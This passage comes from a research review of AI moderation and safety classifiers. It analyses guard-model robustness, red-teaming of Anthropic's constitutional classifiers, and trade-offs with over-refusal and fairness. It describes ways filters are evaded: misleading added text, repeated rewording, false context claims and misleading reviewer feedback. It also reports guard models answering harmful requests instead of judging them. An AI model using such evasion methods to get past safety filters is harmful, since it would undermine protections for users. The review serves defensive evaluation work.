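| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 49.9% | 34.3% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
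| ShieldGemma-2B | 44.9% | 5.7% | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 44.8% | 10.2% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 32.2% | 4.1% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| LlamaGuard 3, 8B | 21.8% | 2.7% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Every model was less accurate on the new prompts, partly because fewer of them were harmless. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with about 7% of the new ones (10 of 145). A model that rarely flags anything scores well on harmless prompts, so its accuracy drops when there are fewer of them.

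This explains essentially all of the fall for the 8B version of LlamaGuard 3. It classified 36 of the new prompts correctly, and at most 10 of those were harmless, so it caught between 19% and 27% of the new harmful prompts, compared with about 22% of the public ones. Qwen3Guard did catch a much smaller share of the new harmful prompts, between 29% and 36% by the same calculation, down from about 91% of the public ones.

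Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges he cannot prove it. The new prompts were also a different kind of problem, not rewordings of the public ones, and some may not deserve to be blocked. One of the paper's examples is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a worried employee might also ask.

Young recommends choosing guard models mainly by how little their accuracy falls. That would favour the 5B version of Granite Guardian, which lost only 6.5 points but was right about half the time on both groups of prompts. Random guessing would lose no accuracy. Recall on new violations at a fixed false positive rate would be a better criterion.

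Young also tested seven wordings of the instructions to the guard models. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1.0 percentage point, while ShieldGemma-2B's varied by 20.7. He suggests that stable results across instructions may indicate that a model will cope with new attacks, but Qwen3Guard, the most stable of the five models in this test, had the largest fall in accuracy on new prompts.

Two models sometimes answered the harmful request instead of judging it. This happened in 13.6% of Nemotron-Safety's responses and 11.1% of those from the 5B version of Granite Guardian.

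### Robustness and the severity of the violation

*Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset, distinct from the guard model PolyGuard, built from more than 150 real policy documents. The researchers extracted over 1,000 rules from these documents and had language models write more than 100,000 examples. For each example that broke a rule, a model also wrote a harmless one on the same topic. To test robustness, the researchers added misleading text to the violations and used software to make that text more effective. The original violation stayed in place, so there was little need to check that its meaning had survived.

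They reported results for the five strongest of 19 guard models, using only violations that all five had caught without the added text. With the added text, WildGuard missed 20% of them, a filter using GPT-4o missed 65%, Aegis Defensive missed 68%, MDJudge 2 missed 78% and the 5B version of Granite Guardian missed 93%.

The models were harder to mislead about more serious violations. In the part of the dataset based on the EU AI Act, Kang and colleagues compared practices that the Act bans, such as manipulating people subliminally, with less strictly regulated risks, such as bias in insurance. All five models missed fewer violations involving banned practices, and WildGuard missed almost none. The researchers think that serious violations may be more clear-cut, and that developers may have trained the models more heavily on them.

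If the same holds on social networks, threats of violence will be harder to disguise than mild insults. But the finding comes from legal categories in one part of the dataset, and those categories also differ in ways other than severity.

*Poly-Guard* and Young's evaluation rank the models' robustness in nearly opposite orders. WildGuard was by far the most robust to added text but lost 46 points on Young's new prompts, while the 5B version of Granite Guardian was the least robust to added text and had the smallest drop on Young's prompts. Added text leaves the violation explicit, whereas many of Young's prompts only imply it. A model can handle irrelevant text well and still miss implied requests, so a single robustness score is of little use to a platform unless it knows which changes the score covers.

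### One try and twelve tries

The results so far come from fixed tests, which use a set list of examples and score each verdict once. A person whose post disappears can reword it and post it again. If each rewording has a chance p of passing, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fixed test would show that a system catches 90% of reworded violations, a person who makes twelve independent attempts has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of getting at least one past it. To reduce that chance to 5%, the system would have to catch 99.6% of rewordings.

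The assumption of independence can make this figure too high or too low. It is too high if some violations are easier to disguise than others. Suppose half of all violations have a 20% chance of passing on each try and the other half have no chance. The average is still 10%, but the share that get through within twelve tries is 47%. If a tenth of violations always pass and the rest never do, the share is only 10%, because trying again makes no difference. Systems A and B differ in the same way, so two systems with the same recall on reworded items can offer very different protection against someone who keeps trying.

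Real errors do cluster in this way. Wang and Song found a correlation of 0.55 between Hy4's mistakes on plainly worded posts and its mistakes on respelled versions of them, where 0 means no connection and 1 means the mistakes always occur together. Because Hy4 was rarely wrong on these posts, this implies that it misjudged more than half of the respelled versions whose originals it had misjudged, and less than 1% of the others.

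The 72% is too low if people learn from their failures. They can learn something from each verdict about what the system detects, so a later try may have a better chance than the first. Measuring this requires an adaptive test, which revises its examples in response to the system's verdicts. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) is such a test, and it found leading models far weaker than fixed tests suggest.

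A platform can also limit the number of tries. If it suspends an account after three flagged posts, the chance of success in the original example falls from 72% to 27% per account. But if the system over-flags, someone who posts three innocent complaints about abuse could also lose their account.

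## What training for robustness does to accuracy and to context

A platform can limit how often someone tries to get past its filter, and it can train the filter on reworded violations so that each try is less likely to work. This training may make the filter worse at judging ordinary posts or reading context. Researchers first described this possible tradeoff mathematically between 2018 and 2020, mostly with images in mind.

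### Three arguments from research on images

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each item belongs to one of two classes and has one strong feature, which points to the right class 95% of the time, and many weak ones, which barely favour the right class. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, and each is shifted 0.03 towards the right class and has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature is almost useless by itself, but the noise in the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the average picks the right class 99.9% of the time.

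Now let an adversary shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. The average leans 0.03 the wrong way, and the same classifier is right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature takes the values +1 and −1, so a shift of 0.06 does not disturb it, and a classifier that uses nothing else stays at 95%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and a classifier's ordinary accuracy is 1 − δ, then

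accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

When p is 0.95, a classifier that is 96% accurate on ordinary items can be at most 76% accurate under attack, and one that is 99% accurate on ordinary items can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

The assumptions behind this fit text badly. The adversary in the example changes thousands of numbers by tiny amounts, whereas a person evading moderation has to change words while keeping the insult understandable to its target. The limit also matters only when the best tamper-proof feature is less reliable than the accuracy you want. If p were 0.999, the formula would cap a 99% accurate classifier's accuracy under attack at 999%, so it would impose no limit. Rewording a post by definition preserves its meaning, and under a clear policy that meaning determines most verdicts, so a system that understood meaning would have a p close to 1.

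Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their example assumes no classifier can be both accurate and robust. They add that real models may rely on fragile features even where a better classifier is possible. This second point applies to moderation. Yue and Vance measured how Claude Haiku uses the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. The word is a fragile feature, but it carries information, so training a model to ignore it could make the model less accurate if it has nothing better to use.

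Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of items that a classifier gets wrong in their original form. Boundary error is the share that it gets right in their original form but wrong after some permitted change. System A in the last section, which missed 10 of 100 violations in every wording, has a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of 0%. System B, which caught every original but missed one new version of each, has a natural error of 0% and a boundary error of 100%. The equation holds for text as well as images, but it doesn't imply a trade-off, because a better model can lower both errors.

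To show that accuracy and robustness can conflict, Zhang and colleagues divide a line into stripes of equal width, alternately positive and negative, and let an adversary move any point by up to the width of a stripe. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because the adversary can push any point into the next stripe. A classifier that calls everything positive is wrong half the time with or without the adversary, so it is more robust than the accurate one.

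In this example, moving a point into the next stripe changes its correct label. The accurate classifier's new label is therefore right, but the definition still counts it as an error. By that standard, a hate speech filter would be fragile if it flagged "I hate immigrants" and allowed "I love immigrants".

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made this catch their main argument in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. A model is too sensitive if its label changes when the correct answer has not, and too invariant if its label stays the same when the correct answer has changed. They tested for the second error by altering handwritten digits until people read them as different ones, such as a 3 that became a 5. One model had been mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate on the standard test under any change up to a certain size.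 On 50 digits that a researcher altered by hand within that size, the model's labels matched those of human readers 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it assumed that such changes never alter the correct answer. Across a range of models, those that had learned to ignore larger changes matched people's labels less often on the altered digits.

The cause is the rule for which changes the model should ignore, usually a limit on their distance from the original input. If some harmless change is larger than some change that matters, no limit can separate the two kinds. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that finding a distance measure without this flaw is as hard as the original task, because anyone who had one could label every new item correctly by copying the label of its nearest known example.

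### Four pairs of sentences

This third argument carries over to text best. For example, under a policy against insulting other users, the distance between two texts could be the number of words someone must add, delete or replace to turn one into the other.

| First text (a violation) | Second text | Words changed | Correct verdict on the second text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're a fool." | "There is nothing between your ears." | 6 | Violation |
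| "Go home, you clown." | "You clown, go home." | 4 | Violation |
| "You're a fool." | "You're no fool." | 1 | Innocent |
| "Go home, you clown." | "He told me 'go home, you clown'." | 3 | Innocent |

The verdict should stay the same within each of the first two pairs and change within each of the last two. A filter trained to ignore changes of up to four words gets the second pair right and the last two wrong, and it may still miss the rewording in the first pair. Raising the limit to six fixes the first pair but not the last two. Lowering it to zero protects the compliment and the complaint, but the training then no longer teaches the filter to catch either reworded insult.

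A change of speaker is even harder to handle, because the words may stay the same. "Hello, clown" is the same text whether it comes from a stranger or a friend, so the textual distance between the two messages is zero.

These problems can arise when training uses a crude substitute for sameness of meaning, such as shared words or similar embeddings. They don't count against robustness as the last section defined it, because "You're no fool" and "You're a fool" have different meanings.

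Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested this on BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models of that period. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers replaced words with synonyms, which should not change the answer, or replaced one word with its opposite, which usually should. SAFER and A2T are both methods of training a model against synonym attacks, and SAFER does this by training on sentences with randomly substituted synonyms. Balanced adversarial training also trains the model to distinguish a sentence from its antonym version.

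| Model | Training | Accuracy | Wrongly changed its answer (synonyms) | Wrongly kept its answer (antonym) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT | A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| BERT | SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT | Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa | A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| RoBERTa | SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
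| RoBERTa | Balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER gave the most protection against synonyms but increased both models' errors on antonyms, as Tramèr and colleagues would predict. A2T cut synonym errors by more than a third and changed antonym errors by only about one percentage point. The conflict therefore seems to arise when training strongly favors one kind of robustness, and training on examples of changes that matter can reverse it. Ordinary accuracy barely reflected these effects. Under SAFER, BERT lost 0.2 points of accuracy while its antonym errors rose by almost six points.

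Chen and colleagues also tried a set of comments labelled for toxicity, but dropped it because adding toxic words fooled the models almost every time, leaving no trade-off to study. Their result is therefore about logical relationships between sentences, in models that are now very old.

Newer models still have trouble with negation. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) tested 16 models on moral dilemmas, and all of them shifted their positions to some degree when the question's wording was negated. The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering was 57% less sensitive to negation than the version that doesn't. Training can also help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports large gains on negation tests after training on examples written for the purpose. Embedding models trained on these examples kept their general abilities, but a language model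 trained on them got slightly worse at mathematics.

### Training guard models on paraphrases

*Guarding the Meaning* (November 2025) reports the most direct test of robustness training on guard models. Pinneri and Louizos trained the six models from the last section to be more consistent, without human labels.

The researchers built the training data from chatbot responses to prompts in ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset. As in their tests, a small language model (Qwen 1.5 4B) reworded the responses and checked that the meaning was unchanged, with a warning to watch for negations. They discarded the versions it rejected and selected sets of versions partly by how much the guard model's scores varied within each set.

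Each guard model gives every wording a score p, the probability that the response is safe. The researchers calculated one target score p̂ for the whole set and trained the model to reduce the average distance from it:

loss = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

The choice of target mattered a great deal. Suppose five wordings score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90. Their mean is 0.49, but most cluster near 0.25. The researchers' rule sets the target at the 25th percentile, here 0.25, because the high scores are the outliers. It uses the 75th percentile when the low scores are the outliers and the 40th when the scores are roughly symmetrical. With a target of 0.25, the loss is (0.05 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.55 + 0.65) / 5 = 0.26, almost all from the two wordings that looked safe.

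The table shows the results of training with this rule. The flip rate is the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase changed the verdict. Accuracy is measured on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses that people labelled for safety.

| Guard model | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3, 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
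| LlamaGuard 3, 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

Flip rates fell by 58% on average. Accuracy rose for five of the six models, and by an average of 1.6 percentage points across all six (the paper's figure of about 2.5% is a relative gain). The flip rates before and after training are both higher than they would be in use, because they weight three groups of responses equally even though the "clearly unsafe" group is very small. ShieldGemma's gains mean little, since it was wrong more often than right on this benchmark both before and after training.

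Even so, this is good evidence that training for consistency need not lower accuracy. When Pinneri and Louizos used the plain mean as the target in the same experiments, the models flipped even less often in most comparisons, but accuracy fell by about 1% in relative terms. The mean pulled scores upwards, so the models became consistent partly by calling more things safe.

Calibration improved for the LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma models but got worse for both Granite models, whose calibration error rose from 4.7% to 8.9% and from 8.7% to 12.7%.

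The effect on wrongful flags is less reassuring. A flip from a clearly safe score is often a wrongful flag, and after training, such flips rose for three of the six models in writing styles absent from the training data, such as legal language and pirate talk. For Granite's 8B model they rose from 19% to 27%. These comparisons are rough because training changes which responses count as clearly safe.

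One example that the paper presents as a success looks like a failure. Before training, LlamaGuard's 8B model gave "Don't let anyone in" a safety score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" 0.90. After training, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44. They are closer together, as intended, but the second sentence, an ordinary security instruction, is now below the threshold of 0.5. The two sentences also differ in meaning, since the second lets authorised people in. In another pair, the paper treats "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" as equivalent to "They should go back to their own country", though many moderators would judge the latter more harshly.

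Pinneri and Louizos did not test edits that should change the verdict. A guard model that stopped distinguishing "a fool" from "no fool" would score just as well on their consistency measure. The accuracy benchmark would reveal the problem only if it contained many such sentences, and the experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that overall accuracy may reflect little of it. Pinneri and Louizos also left out users' posts, languages other than English and the identity of the speaker.

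Training a model on paraphrases may not make it robust to other kinds of evasion. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that training on paraphrases alone usually gave little protection against swapped words or inserted sentences, and that combining several kinds of training worked better.

### What stronger filters refuse

Anthropic has published figures on the drawbacks of robustness in a system that real customers use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that stop the company's chatbot, Claude, from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developers write a "constitution", a list of what the chatbot may and may not discuss, and language models generate training examples from it. The examples are then paraphrased, translated and otherwise reworded to make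 them more varied.

The first version of the filter was very robust. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody succeeded. But the filter was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

An improved version enforced the same constitution and refused about 1.74%. It also blocked more of the attacks people had made on the first version, although nobody had attacked the new one directly. The developers had added many more examples of harmless content, retuned the thresholds and widened the range of rewordings in the training data. Much of the improvement came from a better curve, as described in the accuracy section, and not just from a different point on the old one.

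A narrower version of the filter, covering only chemical weapons, blocked 95% of automated attempts, compared with 14% for Claude without the filter. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations (about 19 more refusals) and increased computation by 23.7%.

An average like this can hide a large effect on a few people. Sharma and colleagues note that refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. If 1% of conversations were about chemistry and all the extra refusals occurred in them, an overall rise of 0.38 points would mean refusing an extra 38% of those conversations.

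*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the earlier design, which judges the user's question and the chatbot's answer separately, with three successors that judge the answer together with the question. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions, and any method that worked for more than five counted as a serious failure of the design.

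| System | Computing cost | Serious failures found | Failures per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Together, in two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Together, in two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The second row is the most important for moderation. Giving the filter more context halved both the rate of serious failures and the share of traffic it refused. An answer that looks innocent by itself may be plainly harmful next to the question, and presumably the reverse also happens. The added context required 50% more computing. The last system saved many times that much computing by adding a probe, a small classifier that uses the chatbot's internal activity, takes very little computing to run, and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to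 a larger model.

The evidence on robustness is weaker than it appears from the failure rates. Testers found two failures in the second system, where the earlier design's failure rate would have produced about four in the same number of attempts, so the difference could be luck. The combined results are more convincing, with eight failures in about 993,000 attempts on the three newer systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the earlier design. But the questions and the rewards for testers also changed between rounds.

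Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 version's 0.38%. Most of that drop did not come from adding context, because their rebuild of the earlier design already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The last system also refused slightly more than the two before it while failing less often, so there may still be a small trade-off between refusals and failures.

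All these rates count every refusal, justified or not. Most of the 44% must have been wrongful, because few people ask about such weapons, but some of the 0.05% may have been correct. Filtering requests about these weapons is also easier than moderating insults. Ordinary conversations rarely resemble instructions for a nerve agent, but complaints about abuse, jokes between friends and replies to bigots often resemble abuse, so a social network could not expect the same training to block so little harmless content.

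### Context that may be false

The extra context in Anthropic's filters was a record of the user's requests and the chatbot's answers. But much of the context that would help a moderator is only a claim that anyone can make, such as "I'm reporting this", "it's for a novel" or "we're old friends". If a filter accepts such claims, abusers can easily get past it.

Suppose that in one week 100 posts quote an insult and say that the author is reporting abuse, and five of these claims are false. Accepting them all misses five violations, and rejecting them all removes 95 genuine complaints, so accepting is clearly better. If abusers notice and the number of false claims rises to 95, accepting them all misses 95 violations, and rejecting them all still removes 95 genuine complaints. The same wording is then much weaker evidence that a complaint is genuine. A stated purpose is like the weak features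 in the example by Tsipras and colleagues, which were useful until someone started to manipulate them.

Platforms can avoid part of this problem by using context that the author did not supply. If a user writes "He told me 'go home, you clown'", the system can look for that comment in the thread. It can also check whether two people who claim to be friends have talked before. These records are harder to fake, though a platform won't have them for things that happened elsewhere.

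A speaker's identity is much harder to check. In the reclaimed-slur audit, the researchers told the models to assume that the speaker belonged to the group. A platform would have to rely on the speaker's word or ask for proof of race or sexuality, which few users would want to give.

False context can also come from inside the moderation process, where a model may revise its verdict after reading a reviewer's note. In August 2026, Lu, Liu and colleagues reported in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* that misleading reviewer feedback overturned many correct verdicts, both from hateful to harmless and from harmless to hateful, and that defences reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

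### Fairness and robustness in the same services

In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) measured the fairness and robustness of four commercial services: OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective, Google Cloud's text moderation and Clarifai. They used English comments that mentioned a gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation, and 1,147 Reddit comments that they labelled as politically left or right.

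To test fairness, they compared the share of comments that each service flagged for different groups, then repeated the comparison among comments that were similarly positive or negative about the groups. To test robustness, they reworded the comments by translating a sentence into German and back, or by having GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase them, and checked whether the verdicts changed.

OpenAI's service had the largest gaps between groups and was also the least robust. Google's had the smallest gaps. All four services did worst on sexual orientation. Translation changed few verdicts, but on the Reddit comments, paraphrasing turned most "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" ones for every service except Google's. OpenAI's service kept only 35% of its "unsafe" verdicts.

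Some of those changes were correct. Achara and Chhabra read 100 paraphrases of harmful Reddit comments and found that 16 were no longer harmful, as were 19 of 200 paraphrases of the other comments. If that sample is typical, lost meaning explains only about a quarter of the changed verdicts for OpenAI's service on the Reddit comments.

The fairness results are harder to interpret because neither comparison takes the correct labels into account. A service can flag more comments about one group because more of them are abusive. It can also look fair by flagging nearly everything. Google's service flagged a larger share of comments than the others, partly because some of its 16 categories may have little to do with safety. The researchers' baseline, which assigned verdicts at random, scored as almost perfectly fair.

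The least fair of the four services was also the least robust, so the results give no sign that a service has to give up fairness to be robust. But four services are too few to establish a pattern. The researchers compared finished products without retraining them, so the study can't show how more robustness training would affect fairness. The groups used to assess fairness are also the people a comment mentions, not those who write or read it. A service could treat comments about gay and straight people alike without understanding how gay people talk to each other.

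None of the studies cited here has measured robustness to evasion and cultural sensitivity together. Kim, Choi and Kim came closest. They retrained a filter on several English dialects and largely removed its bias, but did not test it against people trying to evade it. A direct test would measure the same model before and after robustness training. It would measure recall on violations that people keep rewording, and wrongful flags on reclaimed slurs, dialect and quoted abuse, as labelled by members of the communities concerned. The threshold would need to be set each time to flag the same share of ordinary posts, because otherwise a model that flagged more of everything would appear more robust.

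## Methods meant to improve several properties at once

Robustness training is meant to improve one property, and any effect on accuracy or contextual understanding is incidental. Four other methods are meant to improve several properties at once. An operator can put the moderation policy in the model's prompt, train the model to reason from similar cases, fine-tune it on a wider range of labelled data, or have a small model handle the easy items and pass the uncertain ones to a better judge. Most of the evidence on these methods concerns accuracy, some concerns contextual understanding, and very little concerns robustness to reworded violations.

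### Giving the model the written rules

Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024), in *Watch Your Language*, ran an early large test of putting a policy in the prompt. They chose 95 Reddit communities, each with its own rules, and collected from each 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 that they had left up. They gave GPT-3.5 a community's description and numbered rules, followed by one comment. The model had to output a decision on whether to remove the comment, a list of the rules broken, a severity rating from 1 to 5 and an explanation.

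In the median community, accuracy was 64% and precision 83%, but recall was only 40%. Results depended heavily on the community. Accuracy was 82% on r/movies and 38% on r/askscience, where the model caught only 11% of the removed comments. Moderators on r/askscience need expert knowledge to judge an answer.

The researchers then tried the same method on new comments from 62 of the communities, where moderators removed about 2% of comments on average. Precision fell to 6.2%, and average recall fell from 43% to 29%. Nearly all of the fall in precision came from the lower share of removed comments, because the figures imply a false positive rate of about 9% in both tests. The moderators' decisions were also an imperfect standard for judging the model. When the researchers reread comments on r/worldnews that the model had flagged and the moderators had left up, they agreed with the model in 48%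 of cases.

Missing context caused many of the real errors. Kumar and colleagues took 4,131 replies that the model had misjudged and had it judge them again with the parent comment included. This corrected 40% of the wrongful flags but only 6% of the misses. They retested only the errors, so the test could not show how many correct verdicts the extra context would have made wrong. The same imbalance would also be expected if the new prompt simply made the model less inclined to flag.

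Another risk of renting a model is that an update can change its moderation results. Between March and June 2023, an update to GPT-3.5 lowered median recall from 63% to 40% and raised precision from 75% to 83%, with the same prompts and comments.

Developers now train models specifically to apply whatever policy they are given. Ovalle and colleagues tested three such models: two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and Mistral's Shieldstral, with 3 billion. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives an example policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, which lists violating content, labelled 1, and allowed content, labelled 0, for each category. A policy on insults could put "insulting another user" in the first list and "quoting an insult to report it" in the second.

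Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence from a real social network in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* They labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand, including 1,000 drawn at random, and gave the platform's policy to general-purpose models that can process images as well as text. For the random posts, the table compares the models with Bluesky's own moderation, which combines software and human moderators.

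| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 (open) | 42% | 67% | 52% |
| Qwen 3.5 (open) | 44% | 62% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 41% |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 22% |

Gemini's F1 is nearly three times Bluesky's, but only about 25 of the random posts were violations. Gemini caught about 16 of them and Bluesky about three. Gemini also flagged about 13 innocent posts, while Bluesky flagged none. At that rate, Gemini would wrongly flag about 13,000 posts in every million. Gemini therefore had much higher recall but more wrongful flags, and the comparison does not show which system would do better if both flagged the same number of innocent posts.

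When the policy gave only a short definition of each label, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Detailed rules about what counts and what is exempt roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%. No model flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. This is reassuring, but the test was easy because such accounts rarely trade mock insults or quote abuse they have received.

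Supplying a policy doesn't help every model. A version of LlamaGuard had an F1 of 14% on the random posts, compared with 44% for the general model it was built from, and supplying the full Bluesky policy did not eliminate the difference. Training on one fixed list of hazards seems to have made LlamaGuard worse at following a different list.

Policies are harder to follow when their rules interact. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots to test ten general-purpose models and five guard models that accept a policy. The policies averaged about 20 rules each, and the model had to name exactly the rules the conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, did this in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. When some rules made exceptions to others or applied only under certain conditions, it succeeded in 35.3%. When the researchers rewrote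 the policies around invented concepts, so that familiar ideas of harm were no help, it succeeded in 12.9%.

Naming the exact set of rules is a strict test. A model that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). The drop when exceptions appear is more worrying for moderation. Under a rule such as "Insults are forbidden, unless someone is quoting one to report it", a model that misses the exception could remove a victim's complaint that the policy protects. ShieldGemma had a similar problem. When its policy exempted reclaimed slurs, its scores for derogatory posts fell too.

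These studies measured accuracy and, to some extent, contextual understanding, but did not establish whether the method is robust to rewording. The method also requires the model to process extra text with every item. Bluesky's full policy has about 3,000 words, and Meta's is almost nine times as long. Including Bluesky's full policy slowed Gemma 4 from 61 posts a minute to 49. Running Gemini on the 4,000 posts cost between $26 and $49, or up to 1.2 cents a post, depending on how much of the policy the prompt included.

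### Reasoning from similar cases

Human moderators often decide a hard case by remembering similar ones. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemini past decisions instead of the detailed policy, its F1 was almost the same, at 59%, but the method took about three times as much time and money. Open models took more than six times as long.

Wu, Lu and Mou (2026), in *CARO*, avoid the long prompts by training a model to produce its own comparison cases. They used Chinese posts in six categories: politics, pornography, violence, bias, gambling and harmless. The first stage of training has four steps:

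1. For each training post, software finds the 32 most similar labelled posts.
2. DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, judges the post and explains its verdict by comparing the post with those cases.
3. If the verdict contradicts the human label, R1 has to reconsider, without seeing the right answer.
4. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, trains on the explanations and labels.

In the second stage, the small model writes two explanations for each post, one with the similar cases in its prompt (r⁺) and one without them (r⁻). The researchers then train it to prefer the first by minimising

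loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(r⁺) / π₀(r⁺)) − log(π(r⁻) / π₀(r⁻))])

Here π is the probability that the model now gives to an explanation, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write explanations with comparisons and less likely to write explanations without them. After training, the model makes up its own precedents for each post, so it needs no search.

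The abstract reports an average F1 improvement of 24.9%, which is really 24.9 percentage points over the untrained model. The paper's other results show where those points come from:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning on explanations with comparisons | 85.5% |
| The same, with R1 reconsidering its wrong verdicts | 88.8% |
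| The same, plus the second stage | 89.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about 20 of the 24.9 points. Of the remaining five, the comparisons alone contribute 1.3 and correcting R1's mistakes contributes 3.3, so cleaner training data may matter more than analogy. The second stage adds only 0.4, though its main purpose was to make the explanations more consistent.

The five-point gain is still useful because it comes in the cases that are hardest to moderate. F1 was 81% for biased posts and 75% for harmless ones, compared with 71% and 64% under ordinary fine-tuning. Simply flagging more or fewer posts would not usually raise both scores.

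The gains were smaller on unfamiliar data. The researchers trained another version on Aegis, an English safety dataset, and tested it on two other datasets, where its F1 was 3.4 and 1.7 points higher than the untrained model's. They did not report what a model with ordinary fine-tuning would have scored on those two datasets, so analogy could have contributed less than these gains suggest.

In the paper's title, "robust content moderation" means moderation that is not thrown off by misleading cues in a text. In the paper's main example, DeepSeek R1 called the sentence "Every Indian person I know dances upon hearing music" discriminatory, apparently because it mentions a group. The researchers consider the sentence harmless, although some readers would object to the stereotype. Ignoring a misleading cue is closer to contextual understanding than to robustness as defined earlier, and the researchers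 did not test reworded violations.

The method adds about 333 tokens of output per post. Another drawback is that reviewers cannot look up the precedents the model invents, whereas they can look up the community explanations that *Mod-Guide* retrieves.

*CHAIRO* (Mou and Wu, 2026) adds an explicit rule to the comparison cases used in *CARO*. A small model first learns to produce comparison cases. A larger model then derives a rule from the post and its comparison cases, and the small model trains again on the rule, the cases and the reasoning together. Average F1 on the Chinese data was 89.2%, 5.3 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.5 points higher than with training on rules derived from one post at a time.

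The rules seem to add little to the comparisons. *CARO* had already reached 88.8% on the same collection with the same base model, Qwen3-8B. On Aegis, the version with rules scored 68.0%, compared with 61.6% for ordinary fine-tuning.

Mou and Wu also gave the derived rules to a different model, Qwen2.5-32B, whose F1 rose from 74.3% to 88.7%. They take this as evidence that the rules are generally useful. But the rule in their main example begins "This example indirectly constitutes discrimination against a specific group", which is a verdict on one post. A model that receives such a rule is being told the answer. A fairer test would apply each rule to new posts. Like *CARO*, the study did not test reworded violations or posts shown with their threads.

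### Reasoning without writing it down

Guard models are slow when they write out their reasoning before each verdict. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) present LR-Guard, which keeps its reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. It learns from a teacher model that writes the strongest innocent reading of a request, then the strongest harmful one, then a comparison of the two.

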